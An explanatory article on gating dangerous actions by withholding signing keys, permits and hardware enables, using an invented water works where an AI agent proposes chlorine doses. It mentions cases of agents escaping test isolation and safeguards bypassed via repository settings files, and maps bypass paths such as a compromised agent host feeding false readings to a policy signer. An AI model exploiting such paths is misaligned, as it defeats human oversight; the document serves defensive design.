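# Layered gating of consequential actions: withholding signing keys, permits and hardware enables

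## Withholding what an action needs in order to happen

Layered gating protects a dangerous action by letting it happen only when separate people and devices each supply something it needs. An old example is a bank vault whose combination is split between two employees. Engineers apply the same method to computer systems that pay out money, install software or run machinery, and lately to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by themselves.

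A *consequential act* is an action whose harm is large or hard to undo, such as a payment, a release of chemicals or a firmware update (new software for a device's own controller). The *actuator* is the component that finally carries out the act, such as a motor drive, a valve or a payment system. An *execution condition* is anything the act physically or cryptographically needs in order to happen, such as current in a motor, or a valid signature on a transfer if the bank will not settle the transfer without it. A *gate* is a component or person that withholds one execution condition until its own requirements are met. A *bypass path* is any route to the actuator that avoids one or more gates, such as a service laptop that a technician plugs straight into a pump when all the gates are on the office network.

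### Checks and withheld conditions

Most software safeguards are checks. A program tests a request, for example by checking whether the user is on a list or the dose is below a limit, and proceeds or stops depending on the result. Everything the action needs is already in place even if the test fails, so anyone who can edit the check, call the code that follows it, or send the actuator a command from another machine can trigger the action without passing the test.

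Withholding something an action needs prevents the action from happening. A pump motor with no current stays still, whatever the software upstream has computed. If a transfer needs a signature and the signing key is in a safe across town, a thief who controls the payment program can fill in the transfer perfectly, but the bank will not settle it. One way to tell a gate from a check is that removing a check makes the action easier, while removing a gate together with the thing it holds makes the action impossible.

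Requiring a signature combines withholding with checking, because something has to verify the signature. If a server does this and then sends the pump an unsigned command, an intruder on the server can skip the signature, since the pump would accept the same command from anyone. If the pump's own controller verifies the signature, the intruder must either obtain a valid one or replace the controller's software. This leaves an intruder much less opportunity, but because the software could still be replaced, firmware updates should also count as consequential actions. Cutting the pump's power avoids the need for verification, provided that no program controls the switch.

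The difference matters in practice for AI agents because their safeguards often run alongside them. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) reviewed five documented incidents from 2025 and 2026 that involved coding agents or developers' credentials. One recurring failure was that a safeguard ran inside the process it had to constrain, so text that subverted the agent could also subvert the safeguard. In one group of attacks, settings files in a code repository bypassed the prompts that ask users whether to trust that repository.

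In another recurring failure, the agent already had everything it needed to act. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to outside services, in which 88% of the servers required credentials and 53% relied on static keys or access tokens. Anyone who copies one of these keys or tokens can use it, so once an agent can reach one, nobody is withholding the credential. The proposed remedy keeps the keys in secure hardware behind a separate program, which the agent can ask for a signature without ever holding a key. The design has not yet been fully implemented, and its threat model excludes attackers with administrator rights on a developer's machine.

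OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in July that agents under test had reached other organisations' real systems from environments that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI called its case a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence when it needed several.

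### Principles from 1975

The usual starting point for the idea in computing is *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, two computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper sets out eight design principles for mechanisms that control who may read or change information stored in shared computers. Three of the principles also apply to pumps and payments with little change.

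*Separation of privilege* means requiring two keys to unlock a mechanism, which makes it more robust than one that needs only a single key. The paper credits R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applies to computers. Once the mechanism is locked, the keys can go to different people, programs or organisations, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. Managers and accountants call the idea separation of duty, which *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* explains as trusting two different people only when they act together. The benefit lasts only while the keys are kept apart, because two keys stored together protect the mechanism about as well as one.

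*Complete mediation* means that every access to every object must be checked for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder extend this beyond normal running to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when people tend to connect service equipment and switch things off. For gating, this means that no bypass path may exist. A check that cannot be bypassed can be as strong as a gate. The paper describes hardware that sits between a processor and its memory and compares each reference with the range that the running program may use. A program cannot skip the comparison because it has no other path to the memory. Saltzer and Schroeder see little protective value in a device that prevents mistakes but that a user can deliberately bypass.

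The same principle makes them wary of relying on stored permission checks. A system that looks up a person's authority in the morning and stores the result will still grant access in the afternoon, even if a manager has since withdrawn that authority. One response is to issue authorisations that expire within minutes.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that the mechanism denies access except in cases it identifies as allowed. A faulty mechanism of this kind tends to refuse access, and somebody who wanted it soon complains, whereas a faulty mechanism that works by exclusion tends to let people in, which nobody reports. A gate that follows the principle *fails closed*, meaning that the action stays impossible when the gate breaks or nobody can reach it.

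Two cautions apply when extending the principle from files to machinery. If several gates are in series, one that is stuck open may go unnoticed for a long time because the others still block the action. The closed state must also be safe. A fail-closed gate on a boiler's only pressure-relief valve would be hazardous, because a fault in the gate would keep the valve from opening.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and explained why no such list can prove a system secure. A secure system must prevent all unauthorised use. This is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it means showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat. Four good gates on one route to an actuator therefore don't show that there is no other, ungated route.

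### The two-person rule

The best-known example is the launch procedure for Minuteman missiles, the land-based nuclear missiles of the United States. When a launch order arrives, the two officers on duty compare its code with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. Each officer also has a launch key, and they must turn their keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. The crew of another launch control centre must also verify the code and turn its keys, so a launch requires opening four locks and turning four keys in all.

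Comparing the codes is a check rather than a withheld condition, because a key turns in its slot whether or not anyone has opened the envelope. The keys themselves are withheld conditions. The distance between the slots is another, because an officer who has stolen a colleague's key still needs a second person to turn it. Requiring the other centre's keys guards against two officers who act together. On submarines, some of the keys are in safes on board, and nobody in the crew has the combination until it arrives with the launch order. Some weapons also have coded locks, called permissive action links, which place a condition in the weapon itself.

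Requiring two people to be present is weaker than giving each of them something the action requires. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft. The European regulator then adopted the American practice of having a cabin crew member enter the cockpit whenever a pilot left it. The crew member could raise the alarm or try to intervene, but the remaining pilot needed nothing from them to make the aircraft descend. German airlines had dropped the procedure by 2017.

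Even the missile gates test only whether an order is genuine, not whether it is sane. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The two-person rule binds the crews in silos and submarines, but the president alone has the authority to give the order.

### Four kinds of gate at an invented water works

*Signing shares* are the parts of a split signing key. Under a *k of n* rule, at least k of the n holders must take part to sign. A *permit* is a signed, expiring authorisation for a stated act, or for the network route that the act needs. (A forerunner is the "capability", which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as an unforgeable ticket that by itself proves the bearer's right to the object it names.) A *hardware enable* is a wire, switch or register bit without which the actuator has no power or ignores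 commands. An *actuator key* is a secret that lets the actuator's own controller verify that a command is genuine.

The following example, including its figures, is invented and combines the four. At a water works, an AI agent reads the sensors and proposes how much chlorine to add. The normal limit is 2 milligrams per litre of water. The agent can add doses up to that limit on its own, using a pump too small to exceed it at the works' usual flow. A higher dose requires a second, larger pump, which runs only when four conditions are met.

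| Execution condition | Who or what withholds it | Requirement | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signature on the dose order | The shift supervisor, the duty chemist and an engineer at head office, with one signing share each | Any two of the three approve the order | The pump's controller discards the command |
| A network route to the controller | A permit server, which opens the route for five minutes | The works' log contains an open order for this pump | The command does not arrive |
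| Current on the enable line | A key switch in the pump room | A technician on site turns the key | The motor has no power |
| An authentication code on the command | A sealed module in the control room, which stores a copy of the controller's key | The operator confirms the dose on the module's own screen | The controller cannot tell the command from a forgery and discards it |

Suppose that heavy rain muddies the river and the agent proposes a dose of 3.5 milligrams per litre for six hours. The agent controls none of the four conditions, so it can only request the dose. The supervisor and the chemist read the order and sign it, so the engineer at head office isn't needed. The permit server opens the route and the technician turns the key. The operator checks that the dose on the module's screen matches the signed order and confirms it, and the module adds the code. The command must reach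 the pump within five minutes, after which the route closes and any further command needs a new permit. Anyone in the pump room can stop the pump without these steps by cutting its power.

If one of the gates breaks that night, the large pump stays off and the small one goes on dosing at the normal limit. Failing closed is tolerable here because the small pump keeps running, but the works then treats muddy water less thoroughly than it should, and the people who drink the water are worse off.

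The gates also rely on the staff to judge the dose. If a faulty sensor has misled the agent and the agent's explanation is convincing, two competent people may sign a harmful order, and the gates will allow it even though they are working as designed.

Another flaw in the design is that the same controller verifies both the signature and the authentication code. An intruder who replaced its software would defeat both checks at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The motor would still have no power until the technician turned the key.

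## Choosing which acts to gate and finding every path to them

The four gates at the water works guard one act, a high dose from the large pump. To choose which acts to gate and where to place the gates, the designer lists the acts that could do serious harm, ranks them by severity, decides how many gates each one needs, draws every path to the actuator, and places the gates where the paths meet. A designer who starts with the gates can easily put them all on the most worrying component, which at the works would be the AI agent, and leave older ways of starting the pump open.

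NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (SSP 51721, 2019) covers most of these steps for equipment on the International Space Station. NASA's public catalogue entry, *ISS Safety Requirements Documents* by Andrews, Garcia and colleagues (2019), lists only the baseline issue of September 2019. There may be a later revision, so anyone building hardware for the station should ask the programme for the current issue.

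### Listing acts by the harm they do

NASA calls a function *must-not-work* if it creates a hazard when it happens by accident or at the wrong moment, and *must-work* if its absence can be catastrophic. Gates suit must-not-work functions, but a gate that fails closed on a must-work function could cause harm by blocking it. NASA does not let must-work functions depend on the station's Ku-band network link, because a single fault in the link could stop commands from arriving. At the water works, starting the large pump is a must-not-work function and stopping it is a must-work function, so the emergency stop needs no permit or signature.

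Some functions belong in both groups at different times. A solar array must open in orbit but must stay closed during launch. In an example from NASA's software handbook, the control software leaves the deployment mechanism unpowered at start-up. It can remove an inhibit only after executing its commands in the right order within four processor cycles.

The list should name harms first and devices second, because several devices may be able to cause the same harm. The works' small pump has no gates, since it cannot exceed 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre at the usual flow. If that flow is 1,000 cubic metres an hour, the pump delivers at most 2 kilograms of chlorine an hour. An agent that can also close an inlet valve and cut the flow to 250 cubic metres an hour can use the same pump to produce 8 milligrams per litre. Starting the list with "too much chlorine in the water" would lead the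 designer to ask what else changes the concentration, and so to consider the inlet valve, which a list of dangerous devices would have left out.

Some of the listed acts need no gate because the designer can remove the danger. NASA prefers to eliminate a hazard by design. Where that is impossible, it turns first to automatic safety devices, then to warnings, and last to procedures and training, partly because nobody can reliably verify that a crew understands a procedure's purpose. The works could stop the small pump automatically whenever the flow drops. It could also feed the large pump from a tank holding one night's supply, which would limit the total overdose even if every gate failed.

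### How many gates an act needs

NASA ranks hazards by their worst possible result and sets the number of controls accordingly. The last column of the table below applies this ranking to the fictional waterworks.

| Severity | Worst result, on the space station | Controls needed | An act at the water works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | An injury that needs no help from anyone else, or the loss of equipment whose loss leads to nothing worse | No fixed number | Washing a filter too often |
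| Critical | An injury that needs treatment but does not disable, or the loss of a major part of the station | Two | Running the main supply pump dry, which would wreck it |
| Catastrophic | A disabling or fatal injury, or the loss of the station or of a vehicle that carries crew | Three | Running the large chlorine pump at full speed for hours |

A hazard needs one more control than the number of failures the design must survive. A critical hazard must not result from any single failure or operator error, so it needs two controls. A catastrophic hazard must not result from any combination of two failures or operator errors, so it needs three. For marginal hazards, NASA still expects the supplier to analyse the design, but its safety panel does not require a hazard report for approval.

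A "control" can be many things, including a procedure or a strong material. For some electrical hazards, NASA asks for *inhibits*, which are physical interruptions between an energy source and a function, such as a relay between a battery and an explosive charge. (Its glossary also allows software inhibits, which block a function in code.) A radio transmitter needs at least two independent inhibits if it could cause a critical hazard, and at least three if it could cause a catastrophic one.

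Inhibits are *independent* if no single credible failure, event or environment removes more than one of them. If one timer switches three relays, the relays count as one inhibit.

NASA's figure of three applies to the station, and other programmes may choose differently. NASA's *HR-31*, a requirement for spacecraft that carry people, sets a minimum of tolerating one failure for catastrophic events, and the design and safety analysis determine the exact level. *Commercial Human-Rated System Certification* (2018), a standard from the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety (IAASS), has separate headings for must-not-work functions with critical results and those with catastrophic results.

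These counts also assume that failures come from broken parts and honest mistakes. NASA defines operator error as an inadvertent action, and its two-and-three scheme does not consider hostile actors, although its network rules do. An intruder can choose the failures that help and cause several within hours. For acts that somebody might want to misuse, the counts are best treated as a minimum.

### Commands that remove gates

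A command can be dangerous without moving anything. NASA classes a command as hazardous if it can create a hazardous condition, power up a hazardous system, remove an inhibit, or reduce the number of failures the system tolerates. A command that does any of these only in certain situations is still hazardous. At the works, "start the large pump" and "keep the network route open until Friday" are both hazardous commands.

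Two rules follow for designers of command systems. First, no single command may cause a hazard, or weaken a control while the hazard is present. NASA similarly requires of safety-critical software in general that no single software event or action start an identified hazard, and that the software check prerequisites before it executes a safety-critical command.

Under the other rule, a block of commands that an operator strings together and sends as a unit may remove no more than one inhibit to a hazardous function. NASA also forbids operators to chain hazardous commands unless the control centre checks each one before transmission, and it expects operators to confirm that each command has worked before the next one runs.

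Without the rule on blocks, automation could turn several gates into one. Suppose an engineer at the works writes a script to save time on wet nights. The script enters an order in the works' log, which causes the permit server to open the route. It then calls the supervisor's and the chemist's signing programs, which both of them have left unlocked, so one click removes two gates. Each gate still works as designed, and inspecting the gates one by one would find nothing wrong. Under NASA's rule, the script could open the route or collect the signatures, but not both. The same limit should apply to any script or tool that an AI agent can run.

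### Drawing the paths as a fault tree

A *fault tree* is a diagram that starts with an unwanted result and works backwards through its causes. NASA recommends a top-down analysis of this kind for projects that have safety-critical software but no hazard analysis of the whole system. The analyst writes the result at the top, for example "the large pump runs without authority", and below it the events that could cause it. The analyst joins these events with OR if any one of them is enough, or with AND if all of them have to happen. (Engineers call these joints "OR gates" and "AND gates", but they are unrelated to gates that withhold a condition.) The analyst then adds the causes of each event, until every branch ends in something simple, such as a stolen password.

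A *cut set* is any group of these simple events that together produce the result at the top. A cut set is *minimal* if removing any one member stops it from producing that result. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst multiplies out the tree, treating AND as multiplication and OR as addition, then removes every set that contains a smaller cut set. For example, "(A or B) and C" gives two minimal cut sets, {A, C} and {B, C}. If B alone were also enough, {B} would replace {B, C}. A minimal cut set with one member is a *single point of failure*.

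Suppose that the works has not yet installed any gates, and that there are three ways to start the large pump:

- The agent's interface is a program that passes the agent's orders over the control network to the pump's controller. The controller closes the starter, a heavy switch that connects the motor to its supply.
- The engineering workstation is a computer on the same network. Engineers use it to send commands to the controller and to load new software into it.
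- The local panel is a set of buttons on the pump's cabinet. Its wires run straight to the starter and avoid the controller.

The tree needs six simple events: the agent sends a harmful order (A), someone misuses the workstation (W), someone misuses the panel (P), two holders of signing shares sign an order they should have refused (S), the permit server opens the route when it should not (R), and the key switch is on when it should be off (K). The table gives the minimal cut sets for six arrangements.

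| Gates in place | Minimal cut sets | Single points of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | {A}, {W}, {P} | 3 |
| Signature and permit, both on the agent's interface | {A, S, R}, {W}, {P} | 2 |
| Signature, verified in the controller | {A, S}, {W}, {P} | 2 |
| The same, with a signature also needed for new controller software | {A, S}, {W, S}, {P} | 1 |
| Key switch in the motor's power line | {A, K}, {W, K}, {P, K} | 0 |
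| Signatures as in the fourth row, plus the key switch | {A, S, K}, {W, S, K}, {P, K} | 0 |

### Placing the gates where the paths meet

Gates on the agent's interface make the agent's own path much harder but leave the other two as easy as before, because someone at the workstation or the panel needs neither the signature nor the permit. The second arrangement in the table is also slightly weaker than it looks, because an intruder who takes over the interface program can skip both gates, making that program another single point of failure.

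Lengthening one set helps little while a short one remains. Suppose each of the six events has a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening in a year, independently of the others. The chance of a complete set is then the product of its members' chances, and adding the chances of all the sets gives an approximate total. With both gates on the agent's interface, the total is 0.000001 + 0.01 + 0.01, or about two in a hundred. Another gate on that interface would lower it by less than one in a million. With signatures verified in the controller and the key switch in the power line, the total falls to about one in ten thousand, nearly all of it from the panel. Intruders do not act at random, so these figures do not predict the chance of an attack, but an intruder who can choose a path will also look for the short set.

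The controller is a better place to check the signature because the agent's path and the workstation's path both run through it. But W alone is still enough until the controller also rejects new software that isn't signed, after which the workstation path requires S too.

The power line covers all three paths if the wiring is right. The key switch must be between the starter and the motor, or ahead of everything in the cabinet. If an electrician had given the panel a separate supply that joined the circuit beyond the switch, {P} would again be a single point of failure, and a drawing that showed only the main supply would not reveal this.

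For direct-current circuits that could cause a catastrophic hazard, NASA requires two inhibits in the positive wire and a third in the return wire, which carries the current back. It added the return-wire requirement after the *Challenger* accident, having decided that power could credibly bypass every inhibit on the positive side, for instance through a loose washer in an electronics box. If that happened, an open return wire would still keep the circuit incomplete and the device off, whereas the same fault would bypass a third inhibit in the positive wire.

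The panel is still the weakest path at the works because it has only one gate, and a catastrophic act should have three. More gates could be added, but the simplest remedy is to remove the panel's start button and leave the stop button. If technicians need to start the pump from the cabinet, an electrician can rewire the start button as an input to the controller, so that it works only with the usual signature.

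With the start button gone and all four of the works' gates in place, someone who gets a false software update signed also defeats the authentication code, so that path has only three separate gates: the signature, the network route and the key switch. The network route counts only if the workstation is on the far side of the permit server's route. If the workstation stays on the controller's own network, it needs no route and only two gates remain.

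Cut sets also shrink while people are doing legitimate work. The technician's key stays turned throughout a six-hour dose, so K is present for any other command that arrives during the dose. If a valid permit is also open, the intruder needs only the remaining items in the set. A designer should therefore work out the sets twice, once with the pump idle and once with an authorised dose under way.

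### Paths that designers often miss

The search for paths works best when it starts at the actuator and moves outwards. At each part, the analyst asks who or what can power it, command it, rewrite its software or physically replace it, then repeats the questions for each person or component found. NASA also has its analysts follow the communication paths from sensors and other inputs to the actuators, looking for any single component that supposedly separate paths share. In NASA's example, backup systems of quite different design have their power cables in one conduit, so a single cut disables them all. A manual override has the same defect if it runs on part of the faulty software it is meant to override.

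Maintenance ports, such as the socket for a technician's laptop, are easy to miss because drawings of normal operation leave them out. Maintenance can also create new paths to the act. If someone clips a wire across the key switch to test the motor and forgets to remove it, the switch still turns but no longer interrupts the circuit. NASA requires designers to consider how maintenance changes existing safety features and how people will verify the controls again afterwards.

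The drawing should also show stored credentials, on industrial computers as well as on the agent servers that Ganesan describes. If the workstation stores the permit server's administrator password, anyone who can use the workstation can also open the route. A nightly backup that contains a signing share counts as a second holder of that share, even if the staff list doesn't include it.

Whoever controls a device's update channel can change what the device does. If the pump's supplier can install new software in the controller over the internet, the supplier's server is a path to the pump. The permit server and the sealed module also have their own update channels. Each channel should have the same severity rating as the worst act that a false update could enable, which for this controller is catastrophic.

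Changing a gate's settings is perhaps the hardest path to notice, because the person who does it never touches the pump. An administrator could lengthen a permit from five minutes to five days, reduce the required signatures from two to one, or register a new phone as the chemist's. NASA's definition of a hazardous command covers all three changes, since each removes a gate or reduces the number of failures the system tolerates. These changes need gates too, and those gates also have settings. The chain has to end somewhere, preferably at a setting that a person can change only by opening a locked cabinet with a colleague present.

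A finished drawing may not match the equipment. For inhibits on direct-current circuits, NASA requires inspecting the as-built hardware against the approved drawings and testing that each inhibit removes the power by itself. After disconnecting the chlorine, the works can test its gates the same way, by trying to start the pump along every path on the drawing with only one gate closed at a time.

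### The cost of gating too much

Every gate delays the act it guards. On the night of heavy rain, the water stays under-treated while the waterworks waits for signatures. Gates also add parts that can break. NASA accepts that in some areas, designing a system to tolerate failures would make it too complex or expensive to do its job, so for structures and pressure vessels, among other things, it relies on generous safety margins instead.

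Human approval also becomes a greater burden as the number of requests grows. Suppose the works required two signatures for every change to the small pump, and the agent adjusts this pump every ten minutes. The 288 approvals a day, at two minutes each, would take more than nine hours of staff time, nearly all of it spent on harmless changes. People who have approved thousands of harmless requests will probably stop reading them, and a harmful one looks much like the rest. They would also bring this habit to the few large-pump orders that deserve attention, so gating the small pump could make the large one less safe.

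A workable rule is to gate an act when its worst credible result is critical or catastrophic and nobody could notice and reverse the act before the harm occurs. The second condition depends on what NASA calls the *time to effect*, the interval between losing control of a hazard and suffering its consequences. NASA applies the same test to software faults, counting a system without redundancy as failure tolerant if it can recover within that interval. Every path to an act that meets both conditions gets two independent gates if the worst result is critical and three if it is catastrophic. Limits, alarms and logs are enough for other acts.

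The rule needs care with acts that are harmful only in quantity. If payments above £1,000 need two signatures, an agent or a thief can still make fifty payments of £900. The limit should therefore apply to the daily total as well as to each payment. At the works, it should apply to the total chlorine dosed as well as to the rate. If staff still receive more requests than they can read, the remedy is to fit a smaller pump or lower the automatic limit, so that fewer acts are dangerous enough to need approval. This works better than adding approvers, which only spreads the unread requests among more people.

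The choice of which acts to gate also goes out of date. NASA advises suppliers to begin the safety analysis at the concept stage and keep it current throughout development. At the works, a new remote-support contract or a new tool for the agent would justify redrawing the tree, since either could add an ungated path.

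## Splitting a signing key so that no one holder can authorise

At the water works, a high dose needs a signature from two of three people. A digital signature relies on two numbers generated together, a private key and a public key. The signer keeps the private key and uses it to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of the message has changed. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. The pump's controller therefore stores only a public key. Reading that key would not let an intruder sign orders, but replacing it with their own public key would.

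The private key needs far more care, because anyone with a copy can sign anything. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, calls the ability to sign a "transferable bearer asset", which makes it closer to cash than to a revocable permission. Splitting the key prevents the supervisor, the chemist or the engineer from ordering a dose alone, as each could with a full copy.

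### Shamir's secret sharing

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method gives each person a single number, no longer than the secret.

The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. To let any two people recover a secret, a dealer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each person a different point on it. Two people can draw the line and read off the secret, but one person can't, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. If three people must cooperate, the dealer uses a parabola, and for k people a polynomial of degree k − 1.

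In a small example of the works' 2 of 3 rule, the secret is 7, the random slope is 4, and the arithmetic wraps round at 13, like a clock with 13 hours.

| Holder | Position on the line | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 1 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 11 |
| Chemist | 2 | 7 + 8 = 15 | 2 |
| Engineer | 3 | 7 + 12 = 19 | 6 |

The chemist and the engineer can subtract 2 from 6 to find the slope, 4. They can then go back two steps from the chemist's point to get 2 − 8 = −6, which is 7 on this clock.

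The chemist alone learns nothing about the secret. A share of 2 could come from a secret of 0 with a slope of 1, or from a secret of 1 with a slope of 7. Each of the 13 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, so all 13 remain equally likely. Without the wrapping, the chemist would hold 15, which is the secret plus twice a whole number, and would know that the secret was odd. The same method is used to split real signing keys, but with a far larger prime, typically one of more than 70 digits.

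### Signing without rebuilding the key

Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share. The signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys its copy. Shamir notes that nobody needs to protect the device against inspection, because it contains no secret information.

However, the device holds the whole key while it is signing. An intruder who had altered its software could save the key the first time three honest executives signed a cheque, and could then sign without any cards. The split therefore protects the key only in storage, which may be enough for a backup that people rarely rebuild but is a poor arrangement for a key in regular use.

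*Threshold signing* removes the device's access to the key. Each holder computes a partial signature from their own share, and the partial signatures add up to a complete one. This works with Schnorr signatures, a widely used type, because they involve only multiplying the key and adding to it. The signer picks a fresh random number r. Hashing the message together with the public key and a public counterpart of r gives a number c. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if its input changes.) The signer then computes

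z = r + c × s

where s is the private key. The signature consists of z and the public counterpart of r.

The supervisor and the chemist can write the secret 7 as 2 × 11 − 1 × 2 = 20, which wraps to 7. The multipliers 2 and −1 depend only on which holders take part. Suppose c is 3, the supervisor's random number is 5 and the chemist's is 9. The supervisor sends 5 + 3 × 2 × 11 = 71, which wraps to 6. The chemist sends 9 − 3 × 1 × 2 = 3. The two numbers add up to 9.

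A single signer with the whole key would get the same answer. The random numbers add up to 14, which wraps to 1, and 1 + 3 × 7 = 22, which wraps to 9. Neither holder has revealed their share, because each masked it with a random number that no one else knows.

### FROST step by step

FROST turns this arithmetic into a protocol. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify it in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591). A program called the Coordinator passes messages between the holders.

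1. **Key generation.** The specification leaves the method open. A trusted dealer can create the key and split it as above, or the holders can create their shares jointly through *distributed key generation*. Austgen, Vilardell and Juels (2026) chose the joint method for *Crossroads*, a system that controls assets on many blockchains, so that no party ever learns a key. With a dealer, a copy forgotten on the dealer's laptop is a single point of failure for the life of the key. Each holder ends up with a share, and everyone receives the group's public key and a public counterpart of every share.
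2. **Commitments.** Each holder draws two secret one-time numbers and sends their public counterparts, called commitments, to the Coordinator.
3. **Partial signatures.** The Coordinator sends the message and the full list of commitments to the holders taking part. Each holder checks that their own commitments are on the list, computes a partial signature and deletes the one-time numbers. The formula is the one above, except that r is now the first one-time number plus a multiple of the second. The multiplier is a hash that covers the message and everyone's commitments, which ties the partial signature to this order and these signers. It blocks a forgery that worked against earlier schemes of this kind.
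4. **Combination.** The Coordinator adds the partial signatures and checks the result against the group's public key. If the check fails, it can test each partial signature separately and identify the holder who sent a bad one.

The resulting signature passes the same check as a signature from one person. One version of FROST is compatible with Ed25519, a common type of signature, so a pump controller that already verifies Ed25519 would need no new software.

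Reusing a one-time number can expose a holder's share of the key. In the small example, if the supervisor uses 5 again for an order whose c is 4, the supervisor sends 5 + 4 × 2 × 11 = 93, which wraps to 2. Anyone who saw both partial signatures can subtract the earlier 6 to get −4, which is 9 on the clock. That is twice the share, and 11 is the only number that doubles to 9. FROST's second one-time number complicates the algebra, but Connolly and colleagues still warn that reuse can expose the entire key. Restoring a holder's computer from a snapshot taken between the two rounds could bring back deleted numbers, so signing machines need different backup rules from ordinary ones.

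An intruder who controls the Coordinator and one of the works' three holders can't forge a signature, but can choose the message the holders are asked to sign. The specification calls holders who sign any message they receive "signing oracles", and recommends that holders validate each message before signing. The engineer's time-saving script called unlocked signing programs, which would be signing oracles.

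A holder can also stop a signing session by sending invalid data or not answering. The pump then stays off until the Coordinator starts again with another holder. FROST also isn't designed to resist quantum computers, which matters for equipment that may run for decades.

### One joint signature or several separate ones

A simpler design gives each person an ordinary key pair. Everyone who approves an order signs it separately, and the controller checks each signature and counts the valid ones. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) uses this design to record who allowed a halted AI agent to resume. Every signer signs the same record, and the verifier looks up their public keys in a registry that also lists revoked keys.

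| | One threshold signature | Several separate signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | The signature doesn't show it | Anyone with the registry can see it |
| Changing a signer | The holders get new shares, and the public key can stay the same | Someone changes the verifier's list of keys |
| What the verifier must support | One public key and one ordinary signature | A list of keys, a count, revocation, and a rule against counting anyone twice |
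| Creating the keys | A trusted dealer or a joint protocol | Each person alone |
| Signing | Two rounds of messages | Each person independently |

After a harmful dose, investigators would want to know who had approved it. A FROST signature proves that enough holders took part but doesn't identify them, so the works would have to rely on the Coordinator's records or require each holder to sign a log entry as well. Some threshold schemes can identify signers who misbehave, and Austgen and colleagues suggest one as an optional addition to their system.

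With threshold signing, a dealer can replace a signer without touching the controller by drawing a new random line through the same secret and handing out new shares. The old shares don't work with the new ones, but they still work with each other. Shamir points out that a share is deleted only when a departing holder makes it inaccessible even to themselves. If the engineer leaves with a share and an old backup contains the chemist's, those two shares still produce the key that the controller trusts. After a departure on bad terms, the works should create a new key, which means updating the controller.

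With separate keys, someone can remove the engineer's key from the list, so the list is one of the settings that need their own gate. Fernandez allows changes to the registry only through a signed record of the same kind.

Fernandez also tested the counting rule by running seven scenarios 1,000 times each. The verifier accepted every record in the three scenarios where the number of genuine signers equalled the threshold (one, two or three). It rejected all 4,000 records in the other four scenarios: one signature where the rule needed two, two where it needed three, a genuine signature beside a forged one, and the same signer appearing twice.

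These tests check the verifier's logic, not how likely key holders are to be compromised. The threat model excludes stolen keys, and no scenario gave an attacker enough genuine keys to meet the threshold. The verifier would have correctly accepted a record signed with that many keys. Repeating a fixed check 1,000 times also adds little to running it once. Another test registered the wrong public key for a signer, and the verifier rejected all 1,000 of her genuine records. Rejection is a useful response to a wrong key, but an intruder who had replaced her registered key would sign with the matching private key and pass.

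The works handles few high-dose orders and needs to know who approved each one, so separate signatures suit it better if the controller can check them. An older controller that verifies only one signature is a reason to use FROST. A small computer in front of the old controller could count the separate signatures and then sign with its own key, but it would be a single point of failure.

### Which coalitions can sign

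So far only people have held shares. Suppose the works wants to avoid phoning the engineer at night and chooses three new holders: the computer that runs the agent, the operator on shift, and a policy service, which is a program that signs any order that meets its written rules. Any two of the three can still sign. The table compares this arrangement with one that gives the operator an extra share.

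| Holders who cooperate | One share each, two needed | Two shares for the operator and one for each machine, three needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one alone | Cannot sign | Cannot sign |
| Agent's host and policy service | Can sign | Cannot sign |
| Agent's host and operator | Can sign | Can sign |
| Policy service and operator | Can sign | Can sign |
| All three | Can sign | Can sign |

Under the simple rule, the agent's host and the policy service can authorise a high dose without a human. An intruder may need to compromise only the host, because the policy service signs any order that meets its rules. The intruder could write an order that passes, perhaps by attaching a false reading that shows muddy water. If the service takes that reading from the host instead of the sensor, compromising the host is enough to get a false signature.

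Requiring all three holders to sign would make the operator's approval necessary again, but it would also require the agent's host to take part, so a crashed server would block a dose even if the other two holders wanted it.

Giving holders different numbers of shares solves this. Shamir describes a company where signing a cheque takes three shares: the president holds three, each vice-president two and each executive one. At the works, if the operator holds two of four shares and signing takes three, the operator must take part in every signature but cannot sign alone. In FROST, the operator's device would take part under two identifiers, with one share for each.

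A role is indispensable only if everyone outside it together holds fewer shares than the threshold. Later changes can easily break this rule. If the works gives one share to a third machine, the three machines can sign without the operator. Adding a second operator with two shares would not break the rule, but the two operators could then sign without any machine. The works should redraw the table of coalitions whenever it issues a share.

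With separate signatures, the controller can directly require one from the operator and another from either the agent's host or the policy service. A verifier that only counts distinct signers, like the one Fernandez tested, can't enforce this, so the controller's rule has to name the roles.

Neither arrangement makes the policy check compulsory, because the operator and the agent's host can sign without it. If the works wants both a human decision and a policy check on every order, it should require exactly those two signatures. There is rarely a good reason to give the agent's host a share, since the host proposed the dose and its signature adds nothing to that proposal.

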